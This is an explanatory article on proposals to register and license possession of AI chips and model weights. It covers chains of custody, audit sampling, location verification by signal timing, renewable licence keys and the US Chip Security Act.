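# Ownership records and licences for those who import, distribute or possess high-risk AI systems

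## What is proposed, for which systems, and where the idea comes from

Ownership records and possession licences are two linked proposals for controlling who holds powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the equipment that runs them. An ownership record would trace an item from its maker through each importer, distributor and buyer to its current holder, an unbroken record known as a chain of custody. A licensing requirement would make it unlawful to handle or keep the item without official permission, and the government could attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it. In the fullest version, an applicant must first prove that it can keep the system safely and that it can pay for harm the system causes, through insurance, a bond, a guarantee or its own assets. Proof of the ability to pay is called financial responsibility.

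Ownership records and licences work properly only together. Suppose a company sells a server full of AI chips, the processors built for training or running large AI models, and only licensed buyers may have it. The seller must check the buyer's licence before delivery, and the regulator must be told of the sale so that it knows where to inspect the server. If there were records but no licences, the regulator could see that the server had gone to somebody unfit to hold it but would have no power to object. With licences alone, a respectable buyer could quietly pass the server on to a person or place not authorised to have it. Moving a controlled item in this way is called diversion, and it is hard to notice when no record shows where the item should be.

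The campaign group ControlAI proposes that data centres and cloud companies above a set computing capacity should need a licence. The licence would require them to track their hardware and to run know-your-customer checks, which establish who the buyer is, who owns the buyer, and what the goods are for.

### Register, duty and licence

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress in 2023 for "licensing or registration requirements" for models above some capability threshold, as Matthews (2023) reports in *US, Other Nations Considering Regulating AI Like Atomic Energy, Weapons*. Licensing and registration are very different, because a register is an official list of items, holders or both, and being on it need not depend on anyone's approval. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed such a list in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, with a simple process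 for gathering basic information as the first step.

A duty requires people who carry out an activity to do something, such as file a report, check a customer or keep a log, but leaves the activity open to everyone. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created duties of this kind. According to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a study by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) for the Institute for Law & AI, the order directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most capable general-purpose models report on their training, their safety tests and the "ownership and possession" of the model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. As *What the executive order means for openness in AI* points out, the order contained no licensing requirement, so a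 developer that reported could go ahead without waiting for the approval that a licence would have required.

The choice between registration and licensing determines how soon a government can start and what can go wrong. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues find different weaknesses in each. The test for who must register may not track risk, and the agency may receive more entries than it can handle while the people it most wants to know about stay off the list. Licensing requires an agreed standard of what is safe enough, which is harder to come by, and staff able to supervise against it. It may also end up protecting the large companies that can afford to apply. A government can open a register once it has a form, but it cannot start licensing until somebody has set the standard applicants must meet.

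Most of the well-known licensing proposals would license an act, such as training or releasing a model, but not possession. According to Matthews, the attorney Andrew Tutt proposed in 2017 an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve certain algorithms before deployment. A self-driving program, for instance, might have had to be as safe per mile as a typical vehicle driven in 2012. *The AI Regulator's Toolbox* (2024), a survey of governance practices, describes licensing the firm itself, as with banks, or approving individual large training runs, as with clinical trials. In all these schemes, the developer applies for the licence or approval.

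A possession licence applies even to those who have developed nothing, such as a hospital that has downloaded a model onto its own machines or a broker with a warehouse of second-hand chips. They possess the item because they control it, and they would need the licence for as long as they kept it. Someone who types questions into a company's chatbot does not possess the model in this sense.

The phrase "high-risk AI system" has different meanings in the EU AI Act and the licensing proposals. In the Act, it means a system put to a listed sensitive use, so a modest program that sorts job applications can qualify. In the licensing proposals, it usually means a system whose capabilities or training computation pass a threshold, and the job-application program would fall far below every threshold anyone has suggested.

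### What can be copied, moved and identified

How well a record or a licence could work depends heavily on what it covers. AI chips are the easiest case, because copying one requires an extremely advanced factory and very few companies control the trade. *The AI Regulator's Toolbox* reports that in 2024 Nvidia designed 80–95% of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 90% of the best ones, and a chip cost $30,000 to $40,000. A regulator could assemble much of a list of owners by asking a handful of companies whom they sell and rent to. But chips are small and portable, and Matthews reports that critics of the comparison with nuclear inspection consider them much harder to track than the rare radioactive material in bombs.

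Weights are nearly the opposite. The file for a model with over 100 billion parameters (the individual learned numbers) is several hundred gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it requires no factory and leaves the original in place, so if someone stole a copy, a stock check would not reveal it. Weights are also hard to identify, because a little further training (fine-tuning) changes the numbers and can produce what is arguably a new model.

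Robots and AI agents do not fit neatly into either category. A robot can carry a serial number, like a car, but its abilities depend on software that its maker or owner can replace overnight, so even a correct ownership record may give little information about what it can do. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, has no body, and its user can start many copies and stop them within minutes. Agents may also be hard to recognise. The *Toolbox* gives the example of Perplexity, an AI search service whose software fetched web pages while identifying itself to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

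### One chip and one file, from maker to user

The chain of custody for, for example, a chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan would begin at the factory with a serial number. The record would gain a second entry when the chip went to a company that builds servers. US law already requires a licence to export the server to certain countries. In the country of arrival, an importer brings the server onto the market, and a distributor, who is neither its maker nor its importer, may resell it. Each would add an entry and, under the stricter proposals, check that the next holder has a licence.

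The chip then joins thousands of others in a data centre, whose operator would need a possession licence for the whole collection. The operator may rent time on the chip to a customer on another continent. The customer never possesses the chip, so this case calls for a know-your-customer duty on the operator. When the operator sells or scraps the server years later, the record would need another entry, which is easy to forget.

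The weights file is created in the same data centre. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how licences might apply at this stage. Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one to train a model there and another before offering the finished model to customers. A custody record for the file would start when training ends, with OpenAI as possessor. If OpenAI placed a copy with a cloud company to serve users, that company would also become a possessor and the record would branch. Users would not become possessors, because they receive only the model's answers.

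If the developer publishes the weights, each person who downloads them becomes a possessor and, under a full possession scheme, would need a licence and an entry in the record. So would everyone to whom they pass a copy. It is hard to see this working for a file that strangers trade anonymously. GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) reports remarks by Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who noted that Meta could not remove its language model LLaMA from the internet after someone leaked it in early 2023. The chain of custody for a file is reliable only until the file is first published or stolen, whereas a chip's can in principle run for the chip's whole life.

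### The three-stage memo

That asymmetry shapes the clearest early statement of the idea, a short policy memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*. The memo is unsigned and undated, but it cites a paper from April 2023 and describes the leaked LLaMA as Meta's most recent powerful model. It was therefore probably written in the spring or early summer of 2023, before Meta released Llama 2 that July.

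The memo's plan has three stages. Under "AI Hardware", the government would track the chips suited to making powerful AI and require a licence to gather a large number of them, for example more than 1,000. Licence holders would have to show adequate cybersecurity and report any large training run. Under "AI Creation", chip owners would report computing jobs above one threshold and need permission for jobs above a higher one. The suggested figure was 10^27 bit operations, which was then just beyond the frontier and cost over $10 million. Under "AI Proliferation", a model would need an independent evaluation before any release. Requirements would be lighter for a company that only lets users interact with a model on its servers, because the company can still correct a model it holds.

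The memo argues that control over release means little without control over creation, because uploading a file anonymously is trivial, and that a developer with undeclared chips can evade control over creation. Controlling hardware alone is not enough either, since the danger lies in what people do with the chips. The memo acknowledges that these controls have gaps, since a determined developer could train a model in segments that each fall below the thresholds, and individuals can fine-tune an existing model with very little hardware. The release licence would therefore cover every sufficiently powerful model, however it was produced.

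The memo would require a licence to possess the chips, but it proposes nothing comparable for model weights. Publishing a model would need a licence only the first time, "after which proliferation is functionally unstoppable", and the memo concedes that a licence for modified copies would be practically unenforceable. The scheme therefore relies almost entirely on the few organisations that have the weights at the start. A proposal to license every later holder of published weights has to show how it could control copies that have already spread, a problem the memo's plan was designed around.

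The memo also contains no test of ability to pay. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, comes closer on this point. Its announcement, which the blog thezvi quotes in *RTFB*, lists permits, hardware monitoring and civil liability reform together. Liability determines who owes money after harm has happened, while a financial responsibility requirement would make applicants prove beforehand that they can pay.

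Other people were proposing much the same structure at the time, though the similarity does not establish who wrote the memo. Matheny called for oversight of hardware, training and deployment in an August 2023 article, which RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023) summarises. He argued that a regulator could track and license large concentrations of chips because so few organisations buy them. Smith, also of RAND, used the same three stages. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) also recommended tracking and licensing large clusters of chips.

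### What existing powers allow, and what is law

In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues used the memo's three labels to examine whether a US president could do all this without Congress. Their short answer was "no". They rated how likely the government was to use each available statute. Export controls were rated most likely, as they were already in use for chips and likely to go further. Conditions on federal contracts and grants were "reasonably likely", though a developer could avoid them by turning down federal money. The memo had suggested that the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons data, might cover models able to produce such data. Bullock and colleagues thought that use "somewhat unlikely" without new legislation.

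The Institute for Law & AI study also shows that existing powers are poorly suited to keeping a continuous record of ownership. The 2023 order apparently based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Officials had mostly used the Act's information-gathering power for surveys of an industry at a single point in time, and the study describes indefinite, "ongoing" reporting as unusual. Export law generally does not apply to software that its maker has published without restrictions, so it cannot ordinarily stop the release of open weights, and an attempt to extend it could conflict with the First Amendment. US law does regulate the possession, use and transfer of certain dangerous germs and toxins through the Federal Select Agent Program, but courts would probably reject an attempt to extend that program to AI.

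At the end of 2026, neither US federal law nor the EU AI Act contains the full scheme. The United States requires a licence to export advanced chips to certain destinations, but not to own them at home or to keep a file of model weights. The federal duty to report who owns and possesses weights lapsed after President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. The EU Act places duties on importers and distributors of what it defines as high-risk systems, but does not require them to get a licence to possess one.

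Washington came closer to licensing AI models in 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested approving them the way new medicines are approved. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* records resistance from the technology industry and other parts of the White House. The executive order that followed on June 2 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" scheme. Ten days later, according to War on the Rocks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The parties resolved the dispute for the time being after nearly three weeks (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026, *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability*).

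The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says such steps together amount to a de facto licensing regime. That seems a fair description of the pressure on developers. But the June letter restricted whom Anthropic could serve, and it did not require Americans to have a licence merely to possess a model.

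## Ownership registers for AI chips

The US government has little idea where an AI chip goes after it is exported. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has no reliable way to find out. The chip's designer may not know either. Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went, according to the subheading of Caro's (2026) commentary, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. Inside the United States, the government does not even know about the first sale, because nobody needs permission to buy.

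A register would cover the rest of the chip's life. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants to track chips "from fabrication to data centre to destruction". The proposals leave much of the procedure open, but a working register would need roughly the following steps.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Each chip needs an identity that nobody can easily move to another chip. A serial number on the casing is cheap, but a forger can print it on a different casing. A secret key inside the chip is harder to fake. The maker writes the key into the chip at the factory and gives the register a matching public key. An inspector can later send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key. The inspector then checks the signature against the public key. Belfield would accept either a digital identifier or a physical one that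 the factory adds.

The factory then opens the entry, recording the chip's identifier, its model and the date. Starting the register at the factory rather than at the first sale lets the regulator compare the number of entries with the number of chips the factory made.

When the chip changes hands, both parties report the transfer, and the entry changes only when the two reports match. If only one party had to report, a dishonest seller could name a buyer who never received the chip, or a dishonest buyer could stay silent. The seller remains the holder on record until the buyer confirms, and so has a good reason to chase the confirmation. Belfield puts the duty to report on producers, sellers and resellers, so the final sale would have only one report unless the data centre had to file one too.

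The company that installs the chip records the building's address, the company's owners and the chip's intended use. The address is the most useful, because an inspector needs somewhere to go. The declared use is much less reliable, because an operator can switch a chip from serving customers to training a new model in an afternoon. Belfield describes a proposal that may offer a way to check it, in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a large data centre. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

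Chips also break, and a technician who sends a faulty one to the maker gets a different one back. If every such swap required the full transfer procedure, operators would fall behind with the paperwork, and many chips that were being repaired would appear to be missing. Resale is simpler because it is just another transfer, although the seller may be a bankrupt company's liquidator who doesn't know about the register.

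Loss and destruction need more care, because either one ends the holder's responsibility for the chip. After a report of theft, the register would mark the chip's identifier as missing, so that a repair shop or later buyer who looked it up would be warned. A holder who reports scrapping a chip should have to prove it, for example with a certificate from an approved recycler who tested the key before crushing the chip. Otherwise a holder could easily hide a black-market sale by reporting the chip destroyed.

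### Three designs, and who answers for a missing chip

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists an international chip registry among four ways to give governments "visibility", meaning the ability to track and assess how people develop and use advanced AI. Its case rests on the fact that sellers can withhold chips, unlike files, and that anyone can count them. The paper surveys options and does not recommend the registry outright. Its nineteen authors say they "vary significantly" in which of the mechanisms they would want.

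Belfield, one of the nineteen, develops the option into a phased plan in his own paper. The United States and its allies would begin with identifiers and a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add a chain of custody and random audits, and later require security features in the chips. In the last phase, they would withhold advanced chips from countries that stayed outside an international inspection system for AI.

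Reports from six companies would cover the start of the supply chain and some of its largest buyers. That is a cheap way to begin, but most chips that go missing probably do so elsewhere. A chip on its way to a smaller customer may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, none of which is on Belfield's short list. Nvidia's report would show that the chip had gone to the server manufacturer, but the register would not record where it went next.

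*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious version, a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt every training run above a set amount of computation, anywhere in the world. Its tools for tracing chips include a global registry, a chain of custody, monitoring of key materials and know-your-customer checks, and it also calls for verifying where chips are after the sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not expect tracing to be enough, so they also propose limits in the hardware and legal rules such as production quotas. They think the scheme would probably fail if any of these three parts were missing.

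These aims require different registers. A government can tolerate a few thousand errors if it only wants to know roughly how much computing power each company and country has. Export control requires knowing which country each chip is in. A worldwide pause needs nearly complete coverage, because one large undeclared cluster would defeat it. A possession licence requires the name of the chip's current holder, even if the chip has never left the country. None of the three papers concentrates on this requirement.

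Belfield's most useful addition is a rule that makes the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible if a chip is diverted. Suppose a distributor sells 500 chips to a reseller, who confirms the purchase, and the chips then turn up in a country where they should not be. The reseller claims to have sold them on, but no buyer ever confirmed. Investigators do not have to reconstruct what happened, because the reseller is the last confirmed holder and is responsible for all 500. Every company in the chain therefore has a reason to check the next one carefully before handing over any chips.

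The rule works less well if the last holder is a shell company with no assets and a director nobody can find, because the regulator can then identify who is responsible but do nothing more. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, uses trade data and corporate records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, which partly involved working out who owned one large importer. A regulator could ask for a financial guarantee before accepting a new holder, or make the previous seller share responsibility if it had skipped its checks on the buyer.

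Theft is also difficult to handle, because excusing everyone who reports a burglary would invite false reports, but excusing nobody would punish victims. Belfield does not say what penalty the last holder would face. A sensible compromise might be to excuse holders who had met a set security standard and reported the loss within days, which would at least give them a reason to secure their chips.

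### How many chips an inspector has to check

A register contains only what people report, so someone has to check it against the actual chips. Belfield suggests random audits, and thinks they would probably be enough to catch diversion without inspectors having to visit every seller or see every chip.

The arithmetic mostly supports him when the loss is large. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips on the register, and an inspector picks 300 identifiers at random and asks to see those chips. If a share p of the stock is missing, each pick has a chance of 1 − p of leading to a chip that is where it should be. The chance that all n picks do so is (1 − p)^n. The chance P of finding at least one gap is therefore:

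P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 of 10,000 chips (1%) are missing, a random check of 300 has a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one missing. If only 10 chips (0.1%) are missing, the probability is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%.

(The formula treats the picks as independent, although an inspector would not pick the same chip twice. For a stock of N chips with M missing, the exact version is P = 1 − C(N − M, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It gives 95.3% and 26.3%, so the shortcut is good enough here.)

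The size of the stock hardly affects how many checks are needed to detect a given percentage loss. The same 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing a 1% loss among a million chips. Smaller percentage losses require many more checks. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 10 chips out of 10,000 were missing, the inspector would need to check about 2,600 of them. Four separate audits of 300 chips each would have a combined chance of about 70%, provided that the missing chips stayed missing all year. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, ten chips are worth up to $400,000, which is enough to tempt a warehouse manager. But they are far too few to train a leading model, so a regulator worried mainly about catastrophic misuse could accept the lower chance of detection.

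However, the 95% figure depends on picking individual chips at random, and inspectors would much rather pick buildings. Suppose the 10,000 chips are split evenly among 100 warehouses, and one warehouse is empty because its owner has sold all its chips. An inspector who checks every chip in three randomly chosen warehouses also covers 300 chips, but has only a 3% chance of visiting the empty one. Diversion may well look more like this than like losses spread evenly across warehouses, since a smuggler would rather take a whole consignment than single chips from many places. Auditors can improve the odds by first visiting new companies, or holders whose orders are out of proportion to their business.

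An audit that starts from the register also cannot find chips that were never registered. To find those, inspectors have to choose racks on the data centre floor and look up their chips in the register. These visits need to be unannounced, because an operator with a week's warning can move the undeclared racks elsewhere.

Honest mistakes also create gaps between the register and the chips a company holds. If 1% of entries are out of date because of repairs and late filings, an audit of 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, even if the company has lost no chips. Inspectors would soon stop taking gaps seriously, so audits are useful only if companies keep good records.

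### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Because inspections are slow and require travel, much of the recent debate concerns ways for a chip to prove its location over a network. The best-developed method measures delay. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds at most 100 km to the chip's possible distance. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is therefore no more than 500 km from it, while a reply from 4,500 km away would take at least 45 milliseconds.

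Belfield says that if a chip that should be in Europe were in China, the extra signal delay would be "a few microseconds". This must be a slip, since a signal travels only about a kilometre in that time. The real difference would be tens of milliseconds, which helps the proposal because a delay that long is easy to measure.

A quick reply shows that the chip is near, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or a congested network, so it is a reason to ask questions but does not prove that anyone has moved the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds the method much less precise than satellite positioning but much harder to falsify, and recommends combining it with a central chip registry. The timing gives a rough location, which can be compared with where the register shows the chip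 ought to be.

The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could put a copy on a computer in the approved country, and that computer would respond promptly while the chip was somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) by physical quirks of its hardware, so there would be no stored key to steal. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. In real use, the method would have to tell apart very large numbers of nearly identical chips, some held by people trying to fool it.

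The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared methods of tracking AI chips in October 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three researchers, explains the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The study covered physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and the timed pings just described. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four of the study's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

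The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. This result depends on what the researchers assumed about prices and smugglers, and Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations". CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, and reserve inspections for following up suspicious cases. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

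Location checks based on ping timing can show that a chip has left the country, but not that it has changed hands. This limitation matters more for a register of possessors than for export control. If a licensed company in Dallas quietly sells its chips to an unlicensed one across the street, the pings will look the same.

### How much smuggling there is

Tavenner's introduction to the interview cites "one estimate" that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The introduction does not name a source or attribute the figure to CSET. Feldgoise later mentions statistical models of the total by researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, and at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The figure presumably comes from one of these models, although the interview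 does not link them.

The models start by adding up the more than ten smuggling schemes that indictments and investigative journalism have exposed, which gives a minimum. The researchers then have to estimate how much smuggling remains hidden, and Feldgoise points out that it matters a great deal whether that share is 50% or 90%. The true total is twice what investigators have found if the share is 50% and ten times as much if it is 90%, so two careful people could use the same indictments and reach estimates that differ by a factor of five.

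The figure of 450,000 is best treated as a rough indication of scale. The case for better records does not depend on it, because the schemes already exposed show that chips are smuggled despite the current system. The total is uncertain because there is no register. If a government had recorded every chip from the factory onwards, it could count those whose holders could not produce them, instead of inferring the total from the smugglers it happened to catch.

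### Chips that need a licence key to run

Audits and pings can reveal that a chip is missing but cannot recover it, so some proposals would make the chip useless to anyone who was not supposed to have it. In Belfield's version, which he calls remote enforcement, a small extra processor on the chip requires a signed certificate at intervals, and the chip slows down or stops if the certificate does not arrive. If a chip were diverted, the authority would withhold the next certificate.

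Al Ramiah and colleagues include a related idea called offline licensing. In a typical design, the licence is a signed file that permits a certain amount of computation. The holder loads the file, and the chip checks the signature and counts down the remaining allowance. When it runs out, the holder needs another file. The chip never has to connect to the internet, so the method could suit a data centre that keeps its machines offline for security.

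Renewable keys would solve the problem of the chips moved across the street in Dallas. The new owner could get the next key only by registering and, where possession requires a licence, showing that licence. After an unreported sale, the chip would keep working for perhaps a few more weeks. Owners would therefore have to keep the register up to date to keep their machines running, whereas an ordinary register relies on their honesty and occasional inspections.

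The drawback of this mechanism is that it is also a kill switch. If a thief obtained the authority's signing key, they could license every stolen chip in the world. If the authority's computers failed, systems at hospitals and banks could shut down. A government could also withhold keys from a company or a country for political reasons, which foreign customers have good reason to consider before they buy.

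Mechanisms that require changes to the chip are also among the least ready to deploy, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge. Belfield leaves them to the third phase of his plan because designers need time to add them without making chips slower, more expensive or less secure. Smugglers have physical possession of the chips, so a licence key is only as effective as the chip's resistance to tampering in a laboratory.

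### The Chip Security Act

The US proposal closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, is much more modest. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

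The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who wants the bill to go further, quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip. The rule would cover advanced chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Companies would have to inform BIS when the mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place or there was evidence of tampering. The 2025 version allowed only 180 days for each of these steps.

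"Mechanism" here can mean periodic inspections or timed pings. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, it can also mean statements by the companies themselves. Commerce would decide which mechanisms to accept. If it accepted a company's word, the Act would rely on a method that is not on CSET's list of candidates. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, and the audit arithmetic gives good reason to worry about that.

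Stronger mechanisms could take until about 2030. Commerce would have two years to assess them and then up to two more in which it "may" require them, where the earlier text had "shall". The bill would not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to a clause quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund campaign document in favour of the bill. Those mechanisms would presumably include renewable licence keys.

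Section 6(c) of the committee's text comes closest to an ownership register. It allows, but does not require, Commerce to record the location and end user of each exported advanced chip. Rehman would like to make this compulsory. Either way, the record would leave out chips that stay in the United States, which any domestic possession licence would need to cover.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the Act and two other chip measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often add proposals to it that might not pass alone. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales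 to China*). On December 8, a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, which is more than 4,000 pages long. It contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Chip tracking was therefore close to becoming law in early December, but negotiators may have changed the details of the March text.

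The chip industry opposes the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives who worked with him on the technical questions had said the company could implement the safeguards. They put nothing in writing, but he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

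Foster advocates for the bill and was recalling private conversations, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm them. His account is still plausible, because in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

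Foster and the association may also be talking about different things. Nvidia's engineers can be quite sure that they could make a chip respond to a ping, but nobody has yet tested whether such a system would work across millions of chips when people are trying to deceive it. "Untested" is a fair description of pings at that scale, but not of sending somebody to look, which the March text would also allow. The text also asks only for techniques that are feasible when the Act takes effect, and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* offers a range of checks that governments could introduce in about a year. The objection is therefore a decent argument against requiring pings everywhere at once, but a weak one against the bill as the committee wrote it.

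Foster told the magazine that he intends to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require operators of advanced GPUs to hold a licence, which a system would verify before the chip could connect. This would go well beyond the Chip Security Act and come much closer to a possession licence enforced through the hardware.

### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and old chips

Sastry and colleagues recognise that governing computing power could expose people's private lives, and they propose excluding small-scale and non-AI computing. A register of everybody with a good graphics card would be intrusive and nearly useless, since a gaming computer cannot train a frontier model. With that exclusion, the register would overwhelmingly list companies, and the remaining privacy question concerns their customers. A timed ping reveals a chip's identity and rough location, but not whose data it is processing.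 Operators' declarations of how they use their chips are more sensitive, and requiring them to name their customers would raise greater privacy concerns.

The risk to companies' trade secrets is greater. Knowing how many chips a laboratory has bought, and where it has put them, would help a rival guess what it is about to train. A complete list would also attract thieves, because it would show which buildings contain several hundred million dollars' worth of portable equipment. Belfield suggests that governments share only limited, aggregated figures about data centres with one another. That helps with leaks between countries, but inspectors still need the individual entries in the national register, so the register must be at least as secure as the companies listed in it.

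The cost of registration and checks looks small relative to the price of the chips. If they cost $100 over a chip's life, an illustrative figure, they would add about 0.3% to the price of a $35,000 chip. It is less clear that the government could handle its share of the work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as already extremely short of resources. If the agency cannot follow up the leads it has, it will gain little from a system that sends it thousands more, so money for investigators matters at least as much as the technology.

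Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different complaint, that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may be running ordinary cloud services for an American company, or it may belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone. It is also a reason to keep a register that supplies the missing context by recording who holds the chip and who owns the holder. Neither location tracking nor a register would reveal a customer who rents the chip from abroad. The December defence bill would deal with that case separately, by making Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom Shepardson and Freifeld cite.

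Chips sold before a register opens are the hardest to register. Nobody has a complete list of them, and the people who should not have them are the least likely to declare them. A government could offer a period in which holders declare their existing stock without penalty, and afterwards refuse repairs, warranties and software updates for unregistered chips. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would cover some of these chips more gradually, since it also covers transfers within a foreign country and so could apply when an older chip is next sold. Recent Nvidia data centre chips leave the factory with a secret key for proving their identity, so a software update might be enough to let them respond to pings. Chips older than these would need inspection.

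Unregistered chips matter less as they age, because each new generation does more work for the same money and electricity, and a cluster of ten-year-old chips is a poor way to train a leading model. The decline is slow, however, because a chip from 2024 or 2025 can run a capable model for years after it is no longer useful for training one, and better algorithms keep increasing what its owner can do with it. For several years, a register that opened in 2027 would cover new chips much better than the hundreds of thousands that had already disappeared.

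## Recording who holds a model's weights

Chip audits work because a diverted chip is missing from its registered location. The same check cannot detect the theft of weights, because the thief takes only a copy and every entry in the register remains correct.

Copying is also quick. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under three minutes.

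Meta at first sent LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, so it had something like a custody list. After the weights leaked in 2023, the list was still an accurate record of whom Meta had approved, but it no longer showed who had the model.

A register of weights therefore has the more modest purpose of keeping the number of authorised copies small and making somebody answerable for each. If each holder had a 1% chance (an illustrative figure) of losing a copy in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is about 5% for five holders, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500, by the same formula as for chip audits. Real losses are not independent, because many hosts run the same software and one flaw can expose them all. Still, a regulator who knows that a developer is about to go from five holders to 50 can ask the developer why.

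### What the record could contain

A full custody record for weights would probably need the following fields.

| Field | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who trained the model and held the first copy | Who holds it now |
| File hash | That a file is an exact copy of the registered one | Where an altered copy came from |
| Authorised copies | How many copies the developer admits to, and where they are | Whether there are others |
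| Hosts | Which outside companies run the model | Whether a former host deleted its copy |
| People with access | Whom to question after a leak | Who leaked the file, unless a log shows the download |
| Transfers | That sender and recipient both confirmed a handover | Whether the recipient made further copies |

A register of weights would differ most from the chip register in how it records transfers. A distributor that delivers 500 chips no longer has them, so responsibility can pass to the buyer. A developer that sends weights to a cloud company usually keeps its own copy, so the register should list both companies from then on. Belfield's rule that the last confirmed holder of a chip answers for its diversion has no simple equivalent for weights, because a leaked file could have come from any of the holders.

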